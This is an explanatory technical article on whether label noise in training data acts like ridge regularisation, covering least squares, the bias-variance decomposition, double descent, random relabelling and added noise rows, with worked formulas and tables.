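# Does noise in training data act like ridge regularisation? Label noise, overfitting and double descent

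## What are ridge regression, label noise and double descent?

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard proposed it in 1970, and numerical analysts call it Tikhonov regularisation. It is mainly used to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training data and then predicts new data badly. Label noise is error in the labels, the values that a model learns to predict. Double descent is a pattern in which error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak and then falls again.

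Ridge regression, label noise and double descent are often connected through the claim that noise in the training data, especially in the labels, restrains a model much as a ridge penalty does, even though the objective contains no penalty. Whether this is true depends on the kind of noise and on how literally one takes the comparison with ridge, so both need exact definitions.

### Least squares and overfitting

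Suppose we have n training examples, each with p input variables and one label. The inputs form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the labels form a vector y. Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights form the coefficient vector β. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example of predicting a surfer's time underwater after a fall, using wave height, wave period, water depth and wind speed. With 50 recorded sessions and a constant term, n is 50 and p is 5.

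Least squares picks the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions. Setting the gradient to zero gives X'Xβ = X'y, where X' is the transpose of X. The matrix X'X, the Gram matrix, holds the inner products of the input variables with one another. If no input variable is a linear combination of the others, the Gram matrix has an inverse and the solution is

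β̂ = (X'X)⁻¹X'y.

Training error is the average squared error on the n examples used to fit the model. Test error is the same average on new examples from the same source. Bandeira and colleagues point out that test error only estimates the quantity of interest, the expected error over the whole population.

A low training error proves little by itself. A linear model with as many independent columns as training examples can fit any labels, including meaningless ones. Neural networks can do this too. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and co-authors in which standard deep networks fitted their training set exactly after the experimenters replaced the true labels with random ones.

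### Bias and variance

Suppose the true relation is y = f(x) + ε, where the error ε has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on the inputs. Imagine drawing many training sets and fitting the model afresh to each. Write f̂ for the prediction at some point x from one training set, and f̄ for the average of those predictions over all training sets. The error on a new label splits into three parts:

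y − f̂ = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) + ε.

Square this and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because f̄ − f̂ averages to zero and the new error ε is independent of the training data. What remains is

expected squared error = (f − f̄)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + σ².

The first term is the squared bias, which measures systematic error. The second is the variance, the part of the error that depends on which training set happened to be drawn. No method can remove the third. In these terms, overfitting is mostly a problem of large variance.

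If the linear model is correct, least squares has no bias, and its coefficients have covariance σ²(X'X)⁻¹. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, no other unbiased estimator that is linear in the labels has a smaller variance. A linear estimator with less variance must therefore be biased, and ridge regression is one such estimator.

### What the ridge penalty does

Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

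where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at

β̂(λ) = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'y,

so the whole effect of the penalty is to add λ to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. The inverse now exists for any data, even with more variables than examples.

The singular value decomposition makes the effect visible. It writes X as a sum of terms s·u·v', one for each of a set of perpendicular directions v in the space of inputs. Each u is a unit vector with one entry per example, and the singular value s measures how much the data vary along v. Along one such direction, X'X multiplies by s², and X'y has the component s(u'y). Least squares divides the second by the first and gets (u'y)/s. Ridge divides by s² + λ instead, which gives

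s(u'y)/(s² + λ) = [s²/(s² + λ)] × (u'y)/s.

The ridge coefficient is thus the least-squares coefficient times s²/(s² + λ), a number between zero and one. Statisticians call this reduction shrinkage. The coefficient barely changes when s² is much larger than λ and shrinks almost to zero when s² is much smaller.

Consider data with a strong direction (s = 10) and a weak one (s = 1). Let the true coefficient be 0.5 in both directions, the error variance σ² be 1, and λ be 4.

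| | Strong direction (s = 10) | Weak direction (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Least squares: variance σ²/s² | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| Ridge: variance σ²s²/(s² + λ)² | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| Ridge: squared bias | 0.0004 | 0.160 |
| Ridge: total squared error | 0.0096 | 0.200 |

Nearly all of the least squares error is in the weak direction, and ridge cuts the total squared error of the coefficients from 1.01 to 0.21. But if the true coefficient in the weak direction were 2 instead of 0.5, the same penalty would raise the error there from 1.00 to 2.60, and almost all of that 2.60 would be bias.

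The total error in one direction is smallest when λ equals σ² divided by the squared true coefficient, whatever the singular value. Here that gives λ = 1/0.25 = 4. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the Bayesian version: if the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the ridge estimate is their posterior mean when λ equals the error variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. Noisier labels call for a larger penalty, but the analyst still has to supply it. Since nobody knows the true coefficients, the analyst usually chooses λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest.

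### The minimum-norm estimator

If there are more variables than examples and the rows of X are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm estimator is the shortest of them. In the notation above, its coefficient is (u'y)/s along every direction with s > 0, and zero along every direction in which the training inputs do not vary. Ridge regression converges to this estimator as λ goes to zero, because the shrinkage factor tends to one wherever s is positive.

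Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the same vector. So even without a penalty in its objective, the algorithm selects a restrained solution from the many available. This is implicit regularisation, a restraint that comes from the data, the model or the training algorithm. The claim about noise is that it is another source of this restraint.

### Double descent

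Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment they trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Their model amounted to a two-layer network with random, fixed weights in the first layer, so training was ordinary linear regression on that layer's outputs, the features. As they added features, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 features, one per image. This is the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly, and the classifier there had no predictive ability. Past the threshold the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. A fully trained network on 4,000 images in ten classes behaved similarly, with its threshold near 40,000 parameters, one for each combination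 of image and class.

Double descent does not require a neural network. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak back to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors saw it in minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Opper and co-authors soon supplied theory, and Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* later analysed linear regression for large n and p at a constant ratio.

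Small singular values explain the peak. An error of size 1 in the labels along u moves the least-squares coefficient by 1/s, so a singular value of 0.01 magnifies the error a hundredfold. The total variance of the coefficients is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over all directions. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a column to X never raises the smallest singular value while X has fewer columns than rows, and never lowers it once X has at least as many columns as rows. The smallest singular value is therefore at its lowest at the threshold. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, Bandeira and colleagues approximate the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest by (√n + √p)/(√n − √p). With 100 examples, that ratio is 3 at 25 variables, 19 at 81 variables and about 400 at 99.

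For one model the whole curve has an exact formula. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, take D independent standard normal inputs and fit a regression on only p of them. Let A be the squared length of the true coefficients on the included inputs, and B the squared length on the omitted ones. The expected test error is

- (B + σ²)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p up to n − 2;
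- infinite for p from n − 1 to n + 1;
- A(1 − n/p) + (B + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p from n + 2 on.

Their illustration has 40 examples, 100 available inputs chosen in random order, a total squared coefficient length of 1 and σ² = 0.04. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

| Inputs used (p) | 0 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected test error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.67 |

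The first descent is missing here because a prediction of zero beats every model below the threshold, but the peak and the second descent are clear. Label noise makes the peak worse, but a peak can also appear when the labels are perfectly accurate. B and σ² enter only as a sum, so whatever the omitted inputs contribute to the labels affects the fit as label error would. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) also saw a peak with noise-free labels when they ran gradient descent for a limited number of steps, because learning is slowest along the directions with the smallest singular values.

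According to Hastie and colleagues, error falls beyond the threshold because extra columns let a shorter coefficient vector fit the same labels by spreading the fit over more variables, which lowers variance. In a one-dimensional example from the 2018 paper by Belkin and colleagues, the coefficient vector that fit ten points exactly had a length, after scaling for model size, of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

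Bias, by contrast, grows with p above the threshold when the model already contains every relevant variable. The minimum-norm estimator lies in the n-dimensional space that the training rows span, and this space makes up a smaller share of the p dimensions as p grows, which gives the term A(1 − n/p). In that case, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues find that error is lowest at a model size below the threshold. The minimum can be above the threshold when smaller models leave out relevant variables. The bias-variance decomposition holds on both sides of the threshold, and double descent contradicts only the expectation that variance must keep rising with model size.

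The peak also comes largely from too little regularisation. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that ridge regression with the best λ has no peak when inputs are normally distributed and uncorrelated, because its expected test error never rises as training examples are added. In a closely related model, the error also never rises as the model grows. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because early stopping and other common training practices also act as regularisation.

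### Six kinds of noise

"Noise in the training data" covers at least six different things.

| Kind of noise | What the training data contain | Does the Gram matrix X'X change? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive label noise | Zero-mean error in the labels, the same throughout training | No |
| Fresh label noise | Zero-mean error in the labels, new at every training step | No |
| Relabelled examples | Some labels with no relation to their inputs | No |
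| Input noise | Random error in the input variables, with the labels as they were | Yes |
| Noise predictors | Extra columns of pure noise | Yes, it gains rows and columns |
| Noise observations | Extra rows with random inputs and uninformative labels | Yes |

Additive label noise is the standard assumption of regression theory. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), for example, models each label as a linear function of the inputs plus an error with mean zero and finite variance. A thermometer with a random reading error produces this kind of noise, and its readings are right on average for every input. An annotator who clicks at random produces relabelled examples, whose labels carry no information about the input. Fresh label noise rarely occurs naturally, because someone has to redraw the errors during training.

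The terms "noise predictors" and "noise observations" come from Ullah and Welsh's *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024). They label the noise observations zero, the average response in their set-up. These rows resemble relabelled examples, but they are added to the good data, whereas relabelling corrupts good rows.

The last column of the table matters because a ridge penalty changes the fit only by adding λ to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, X'X. Noise that leaves X'X unchanged can still change the fit through X'y, as relabelled examples do systematically, but it cannot add λ to that diagonal.

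### Two versions of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that label noise acts as a ridge penalty, so that least squares on noisy labels gives, at least on average, the ridge solution for clean labels, with a λ that grows with the noise. We can test this in a linear model by holding the inputs fixed, adding noise to the labels, fitting, and repeating with many new draws of noise. If the strong claim is right, the average coefficients shrink by the factor s²/(s² + λ), which in the example above means a loss of 4% in the strong direction and 80% in the weak one. The claim is wrong if the average stays at the least-squares solution for clean labels. It is also wrong if the average shrinks equally in every direction, unless all the singular values are equal, because only then does ridge shrink every direction equally.

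A second check is whether label noise reduces the variance of the coefficients, as a ridge penalty does. A third is whether it lowers the double descent peak at the interpolation threshold. A well-tuned ridge penalty removes that peak, so label noise that acted like a ridge penalty should lower it, at least at some noise level.

The weak form of the claim is that label noise can sometimes reduce overfitting. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) starts from experiments in which training with noisy labels improved performance on new data. To test the claim, one trains the same model on the same inputs with and without the noise, over several draws of the noise, and compares errors on clean test labels. One well-controlled success is enough, because the claim is only that such cases exist.

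The gap between training and test error is a poor substitute for that comparison. If we fit a correct linear model with 10 normally distributed inputs to 100 examples, adding label noise of variance 1 raises the expected training error by 0.90 and the expected error on clean test labels by about 0.11. Test error minus training error falls by about 0.79, which may look like less overfitting even though the predictions are worse.

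Even if the weak claim holds, that would not establish the strong one either. Damian and colleagues derive a penalty for fresh label noise that falls on sharp minima, where the training loss rises steeply as the parameters change. This differs from the ridge penalty, which is on the squared length of the coefficient vector.

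## Does adding random error to the labels act like a ridge penalty in linear regression?

Adding random error to the labels does not act like a ridge penalty. The least-squares estimate is a linear function of the labels, so zero-mean error in the labels becomes zero-mean error in the coefficients. This leaves the average fit unchanged and makes individual fits vary more, whereas a ridge penalty moves the average fit towards zero and makes individual fits vary less.

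### The average fit does not move

Hold the inputs X fixed, and suppose that no input variable is a linear combination of the others. Take any label vector y and replace it with y + ξ, where the entries of ξ are independent errors with mean zero and variance τ². Least squares on the new labels gives

(X'X)⁻¹X'(y + ξ) = β̂ + (X'X)⁻¹X'ξ,

where β̂ is the estimate from the original labels. The matrix in front of ξ does not depend on ξ, so the second term averages to zero and the average estimate is β̂. The minimum-norm estimator behaves in the same way above the interpolation threshold. Its coefficient along each direction is u'(y + ξ)/s, which averages to u'y/s. The ridge factor s²/(s² + λ) appears in neither case, so the strong form of the claim fails its first check.

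For this to hold, the errors must have mean zero at every input, a condition that random relabelling breaks. They need not be normal or equally large.

Adding a penalty to the same calculation separates the two effects. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, which treats noisy labels and ridge together, derives an expression for the error of the ridge estimate. If the labels are Xβ + ξ, then in the notation used here the estimate misses the true β by

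(X'X + λI)⁻¹(X'ξ − λβ).

The penalty term, −λβ, pulls the estimate towards zero in every sample, while the label noise term, X'ξ, averages to zero however large τ² is. All of the bias therefore comes from λ, and all of the variance (for fixed inputs) comes from the noise. When λ = 0, only the noise term is left.

Replacing the labels y with Xβ̂(λ), the fitted values of a ridge regression, makes least squares return the ridge solution β̂(λ) exactly. But the change in the labels, Xβ̂(λ) − y, is a fixed function of the data. Independent random error does not reproduce this change on average.

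Xiong, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Random Label Noises*. They generated 100 examples with two inputs and true coefficients both equal to 1, then added normally distributed error to the labels. They fitted the model by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients from a small random batch of examples at each step, using batches of five for a million steps. As they raised the error variance from 0.25 to 2, the coefficients varied more but stayed centred on the true values, whereas a ridge penalty would have moved the centre towards zero.

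Strictly, the centre should be the least-squares fit to the noisy labels, because Xiong and colleagues drew the errors once, before training. The inputs in this part of their experiment had variance 20. At that variance, each fitted coefficient typically differs from the true one by only about 0.03, even at the highest noise level, which is too little to notice on their plots.

### The coefficient vector gets longer

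Ridge shortens the coefficient vector. Label noise lengthens it on average, because the expected squared length is

‖β̂‖² + τ² trace((X'X)⁻¹) = ‖β̂‖² + τ² × (sum of 1/s² over all directions).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The cross term between β̂ and the noise averages to zero, so the only remaining noise term is a square, which cannot be negative.

The table compares a ridge penalty of λ = 4 on the clean labels with least squares after adding label noise of variance 1. It uses the earlier data, which have a strong direction (s = 10) and a weak one (s = 1), and we assume that the clean labels give a coefficient of 0.5 in both.

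| | Clean labels, least squares | Clean labels, ridge (λ = 4) | Noisy labels, least squares (τ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coefficient, strong direction | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average coefficient, weak direction | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation, strong direction | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation, weak direction | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Expected squared length | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.51 |

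Ridge and label noise both have their largest effect in the weak direction, which may be part of why people associate them. Ridge shrinks the coefficient there almost to zero, while label noise adds random variation much larger than the coefficient itself.

A particular draw of the noise can shorten the coefficient vector by chance. With normal errors this happens less than half the time, because the resulting change in the coefficients must point against β̂, which it does in half of all draws, and must also be small enough that the vector doesn't end up as long or longer in another direction.

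A similar lengthening occurs in classification. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) analyses ridge and minimum-norm solutions for two-class data with a small constant fraction of the labels flipped. Flipping adds a component perpendicular to the noiseless solution, and this component can be much longer than the noiseless solution itself. Flipping also changes the average fit, since the error it introduces does not have zero mean, but the extra component arises because the model has to fit the wrong labels.

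### How much test error the noise adds

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and we measure error against clean test labels. If the noise shifts the coefficients by δ, it shifts the prediction at a new input x by x'δ. The square of that shift averages ‖δ‖² over new inputs, so for given training inputs the expected added error is the same τ² trace((X'X)⁻¹) as before. To get a number, we average over the training inputs too.

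Each diagonal entry of (X'X)⁻¹ has a simple meaning. Entry j is one divided by the squared length of the part of column j that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. That leftover part lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of the reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up p such entries gives an added test error of

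τ² p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1.

Above the threshold, rows and columns trade places. The relevant trace is now that of (XX')⁻¹, and the same argument, which Belkin and colleagues use in their proof, gives

τ² n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

As in the double descent formula, the average is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. The leftover part of a column or row is then too often close to zero. For 100 examples and noise of variance 1:

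| Input variables (p) | Formula | Added test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 95/4 | 23.75 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.11 |

The added error is positive at every model size, even above the threshold, where the clean fit is biased. The noise cannot offset that bias on average, because it has mean zero regardless of the bias. So the weak form of the claim also fails for additive label noise and least squares, at least in expected test error. Added noise also raises the expected error of ridge with any fixed λ, because ridge is linear in the labels too.

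Label noise increases test error most near the interpolation threshold, which is also where a ridge penalty reduces it most. In experiments on synthetic and real data, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) finds that even a small ridge penalty removes the double descent peak. Additive label noise instead raises the peak in proportion to τ².

With 1,000 variables, noise of variance 1 raises the test error by only 0.11, about as much as with 10 variables. The minimum-norm estimator restrains the fit and would do so without the noise, so the small increase does not show that noise acts as a regulariser. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, approximates the increase as τ²n/p for p much larger than n, which gives 0.10 in this example. The increase tends to zero as the model grows, but the noise never lowers the error.

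Label error with mean zero is also harmful outside least squares. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. The paper compares two ways of labelling the same inputs. In one, the learner sees the true probability for each example and, with more examples than variables, can recover the true coefficients exactly. In the other, it sees a yes or no drawn with that probability, so the label matches the probability on average but not on each example.

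Rotation-invariant methods, such as ridge, treat all directions in input space alike. When only a few of the variables matter, training on the drawn labels gives every such method an excess loss of at least the order of (p − 1)/n, and early stopping does not avoid this. Even a well-chosen ridge penalty therefore cannot remove all the excess loss caused by this kind of label error.

### Redrawing the noise

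One might object that a single draw of noise is an unfair test, and that a regularising effect could emerge if the errors changed during training. Let f be the vector of a model's predictions on the training inputs, with its parameters held fixed. The squared error on noisy labels is

‖y + ξ − f‖² = ‖y − f‖² + 2ξ'(y − f) + ‖ξ‖².

Averaged over redrawn noise, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes nτ²:

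average of ‖y + ξ − f‖² = ‖y − f‖² + nτ².

The extra nτ² is the same for every choice of parameters, so it cannot change which parameters minimise the average. A ridge penalty adds λ‖β‖², which depends on the parameters. Error in the inputs can add a term of that kind because the coefficients multiply that error, but they do not multiply error in the labels.

In linear regression, redrawing the label noise many times averages it out. Suppose an analyst makes 100 copies of the training set, adds fresh noise of variance τ² to the labels of each copy, and fits one model to all of them. This is the same as fitting the average noisy label of each example, whose noise variance is τ²/100. With 100 original examples, 50 variables and τ² = 1, the test error added by the noise falls from 1.02 with one noisy copy to about 0.01 with 100. More copies bring the fit closer to the one that the clean labels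 would have given.

*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) reached the same conclusion for multilayer neural networks. It derived the objective that training minimises when noise is added to the inputs, outputs, weights or weight updates. In the limit of weak noise, output noise changed the objective only by a constant, and the paper concluded that it "cannot improve generalization". Output noise and label noise are interchangeable here because squared error depends only on the difference between output and label.

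An then ran simulations on one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved performance on new data in both, while weight noise improved it only in the classification problem. The other kinds of noise, including output noise, had practically no effect.

The derivation of the constant is sound, but the stronger claim, "cannot improve generalization", holds only under certain conditions, including that training finds the minimum of the averaged objective. If the label errors are drawn once and then kept, they don't average out, and a large network can fit them. For that case, Arpit derives an approximation for a network that fits the clean labels and then adjusts slightly to fit noisy ones. In this approximation, the noise adds variance to the test predictions, mostly along directions that matter for new inputs but that the training data barely determine. This result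 has the same form as the linear one, with the network's sensitivity to its parameters in place of X.

The argument also leaves out the path that the coefficients follow during training. This hardly matters in linear regression. Xiong and colleagues show that the disturbance from a label error is the error times the input, whatever the current coefficients are, so no region of coefficient space is less noisy than another. In a nonlinear network the disturbance depends on the parameters, and *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) finds that label noise can then help through the training dynamics. Noise may also help with optimisation alone. *Training neural networks with additive noise in the desired signal* (1999) reports much faster training after adding gradually decreasing noise to the targets. Neither finding contradicts An's calculation, which is about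 the objective, but two simulated problems are weak evidence for a general rule about networks.

With absolute error, unlike squared error, averaging over label noise changes the shape of the objective by smoothing the loss for small errors. It still does not add a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector.

### Why people might think that noise supplies the penalty

Loose wording is probably one reason people think label noise acts like a ridge penalty. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes adding noise to "the training data" of a linear regression as equivalent to regularisation, but its theorem adds noise only to the inputs. A reader who takes "training data" to include the labels will wrongly apply the result to label noise. Ullah and Welsh trace the ridge interpretation of noisy data to work on measurement error in the inputs, including Bishop's 1995 result.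 *Quantum machine learning* (2017) also credits Bishop with the first direct link between input noise and Tikhonov regularisation.

A more interesting cause is that noisier labels really do go together with stronger ridge penalties. For independent standard normal inputs, Nakkiran and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the ridge coefficients is an average, over possible training inputs, of a sum of terms

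(aλ² + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)²,

one for each of the p directions, where σ² is the variance of the label error and a = ‖β‖²/p is the average squared true coefficient. Each term is the squared bias plus the variance in one direction, so, as in the earlier ridge example, every term with s > 0 is smallest at λ = σ²/a. (When s = 0 the term does not depend on λ.) The best ridge strength is therefore

λ = pσ²/‖β‖²,

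whatever the number of training examples.

Let p = 50 and ‖β‖² = 1. If the labels already contain error of variance 0.25, the best λ is 12.5. Add further label noise of variance 1, so that σ² rises to 1.25, and the best λ becomes 62.5. With 100 training examples, the expected error on clean test labels is approximately:

| Penalty | σ² = 0.25 | σ² = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| λ = 12.5 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
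| λ = 62.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The noisier data need five times as much explicit regularisation, whereas they would need less if the added noise acted as a ridge penalty. Without any penalty, the fit to the noisier labels is worse than predicting zero everywhere, which has an error of 1. The stronger penalty does harm at the lower noise level but cuts the error by almost two thirds at the higher one.

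Noisier labels tend to make cross-validation select a larger λ, which shrinks the fitted coefficients. This shrinkage comes from the explicit penalty and disappears if λ is set to zero. An analyst who tunes λ by cross-validation could therefore easily miss that label noise alone does not shrink the coefficients.

The formula λ = pσ²/‖β‖² applies only to inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) find that, for a fixed input matrix of any shape, the best λ equals the noise variance times a factor that depends on the matrix's singular values, how the true coefficients line up with the corresponding singular vectors, and λ itself. They solve for λ by repeated substitution, which they prove converges when the noise is small enough.

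The true coefficients and the noise variance are unknown in practice and have to be estimated. Estimating ‖β‖² from the least-squares coefficients gives too large a value, because label noise lengthens the vector. In the example with σ² = 1.25, the expected squared length of the least-squares estimate is about 2.28, while the true value is 1. Using 2.28 in the formula gives a λ of about 27, when the best value is 62.5. Timmermans and Alvarez instead estimate the coefficients with a preliminary ridge fit, and in their tests on synthetic data the resulting penalty was close to optimal over a wide range of noise levels.

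## What happens when some labels are replaced at random?

Replacing some labels at random shrinks the coefficients of a linear regression, even though the objective contains no penalty. If a fraction ρ of the labels are unrelated to their inputs, the least-squares coefficients tend to 1 − ρ times their true values as the data grow. This is the closest label noise comes to acting like ridge in linear regression. But random replacement adds variance, and it shrinks the coefficients by the same proportion in every direction, whereas ridge shrinks them much more in directions where the inputs vary little.

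### Every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion

Suppose the inputs and labels all have mean zero, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. In a genuine example y = x'β + ε, so the product xy averages Σβ. In a relabelled example the label is independent of x, and the product averages zero. If we choose the relabelled examples without regard to their inputs or labels, the average over the whole training set is (1 − ρ)Σβ. In large samples, least squares multiplies this by Σ⁻¹ and returns

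Σ⁻¹(1 − ρ)Σβ = (1 − ρ)β.

This is consistent with the earlier result that zero-mean label error does not change the average fit, because the error from random replacement does not average zero for each example. If an example's true label is 5 and its replacement averages 0, its error averages −5. The error therefore depends on the true label, and through it on the inputs.

The same calculation shows which penalty relabelling imitates. If we replace each label with probability ρ by a random value with mean zero, the average new label vector is (1 − ρ)y, and the average least-squares fit is (1 − ρ)β̂. That is exactly the vector that minimises

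‖y − Xβ‖² + κ‖Xβ‖², with κ = ρ/(1 − ρ),

because the second term multiplies the Gram matrix by 1 + κ = 1/(1 − ρ). On average, then, relabelling penalises the squared length of the predictions, Xβ, and ridge penalises the squared length of the coefficients. The two agree only if all the singular values of X are equal. They also behave differently as data accumulate. A fixed λ matters less and less because s² grows with the number of examples, but relabelling 20% of the labels takes 20% off the coefficients however many examples there are.

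Statisticians who merge files treat this shrinkage as a bias to remove. If one file holds people's incomes, another holds their education, and the two share no identifier, some incomes end up matched to the wrong person. Slawski, Diao and Ben-David (2019), in *A Pseudo-Likelihood Approach to Linear Regression with Partially Shuffled Data*, prove that with independent standard normal inputs and randomly chosen mismatches, the expected least-squares estimate is exactly (1 − ρ)β, even in small samples. If ρ is known, dividing the estimate by 1 − ρ removes the bias but increases the variance.

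The share of mismatched records can be large. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, simulated two files of 250 and 300 records with 200 people in common. When they linked records that agreed on every available variable, 41% of the links were false. Their own method reduced this to 18%. If the false links were random, a regression on the linked data would keep 59% of the true slope with the first method and 82% with the second. In practice, false links are rarely quite random, because they tend to join people of the same age, sex or postcode, whose labels may be similar.

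The factor 1 − ρ depends on relabelling being unrelated to the inputs. Suppose a single input equals ±1 in half of the examples and ±3 in the other half. Relabelling 40% of the examples at ±3, which is 20% of the data, shrinks the slope to 0.64 of its true value, while relabelling 40% of those at ±1, also 20% of the data, shrinks it only to 0.96. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) simulates a similar problem, with about 30% mismatches that fall mostly on low values of the input. A correction that assumes random mismatches stayed biased, but it did much better when given the true distribution of the mismatched labels.

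### Noise observations and the ridge approximation

A closer link to ridge comes from adding rows. Keep the n genuine rows, X and y, and append m noise observations with random inputs W and labels of zero. Least squares now minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + ‖0 − Wβ‖² = ‖y − Xβ‖² + β'W'Wβ,

and the solution is

(X'X + W'W)⁻¹X'y.

The noise rows add W'W where ridge adds λI. If W consists of p rows, each with √λ in a different column and zeros elsewhere, W'W equals λI and the result is exactly ridge regression. If W instead has m rows of independent entries with mean zero and variance 1, W'W averages mI, which suggests ridge with λ = m.

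Ullah and Welsh prove a large-sample version of this. They assume that the genuine and the noise rows both contain independent standard normal inputs, that the noise labels are zero, and that the number of inputs stays fixed. The total number of rows grows, and the genuine share of them tends to some limit below 1. The distance between the least-squares estimate and the ridge estimate with λ = m then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n + m). The reason is visible in the difference between the two estimates:

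(X'X + W'W)⁻¹(mI − W'W)β̂(m).

The entries of mI − W'W are of order √m, and the inverse in front is of order 1/(n + m).

This gives only limited support for the ridge comparison. The ordinary sampling error of a regression coefficient also falls like one over the square root of the number of rows, so the theorem does not show that the two estimates differ by less than sampling error. In small samples W'W can be far from mI. With 20 noise rows, each diagonal entry averages 20 but has a standard deviation of 6.3, and with more than 20 inputs W'W leaves some directions without any penalty. Ullah and Welsh also describe a variant by Kobak and co-authors, who multiply every noise row by √(λ/m). As m grows, W'W then approaches λI for whatever λ the analyst chooses.

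A bigger problem is that the theorem cannot tell ridge from proportional shrinkage. When the genuine inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, X'X is close to nI, and ridge with λ = m multiplies every coefficient by about n/(n + m). Inputs with unequal variances separate the two. Suppose we have 80 genuine rows with two uncorrelated inputs, one with variance 4 and one with variance 0.25, and we add 20 noise rows whose inputs come from the same distribution. Using the expected Gram matrices, the coefficients shrink by these factors:

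| | Input with variance 4 | Input with variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with 20 noise rows | 320/(320 + 80) = 0.80 | 20/(20 + 5) = 0.80 |
| Ridge with λ = 20 | 320/(320 + 20) = 0.94 | 20/(20 + 20) = 0.50 |

The noise rows vary more along the first input, so they penalise its coefficient more. To reproduce the ridge factors, they would need variance 1 in both inputs, whatever the genuine data look like. An analyst who generates the noise rows can give them those variances, but uninformative rows in real data are more likely to resemble the rest of the data. When they do, they shrink every coefficient by the same factor, as relabelling does.

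### Adding noise rows or corrupting good ones

Suppose a training set has 80 genuine rows and 20 uninformative ones. The fitted model performs the same whether someone added the 20 rows or relabelled 20 genuine ones. But to judge whether the noise helped, we have to compare that model with one trained on 80 genuine rows in the first case and 100 in the second.

Let there be 50 independent standard normal inputs, a squared coefficient length of 1 and label error of variance 1.25, as in the noisier of the two earlier ridge examples. The expected errors on clean test labels are:

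| Training data and method | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 80 genuine rows, least squares | 2.16 |
| 80 genuine rows and 20 noise rows with random labels, least squares | 1.68 |
| 80 genuine rows and 20 noise rows with zero labels, least squares | 1.22 |
| 100 genuine rows, least squares | 1.28 |
| 80 genuine rows, ridge with λ = 20 | 0.67 |

The random labels here have the same variance as the genuine ones. Adding 20 randomly labelled rows to the 80 genuine ones lowers the error from 2.16 to 1.68, which supports the weak form of the claim, that noise can reduce overfitting in plain linear regression. But if the 20 rows had genuine labels to begin with, randomising those labels raises the error from 1.28 to 1.68.

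Relabelling genuine rows at random in this way never lowers the expected error of least squares. It replaces a label error of variance σ² with the difference between a random label and x'β. The random label alone contributes a variance of σ² + ‖β‖², and the missing x'β can only add to the squared error. Relabelling does cause shrinkage, but it also raises the variance, so there is no reduction in variance to justify the shrinkage.

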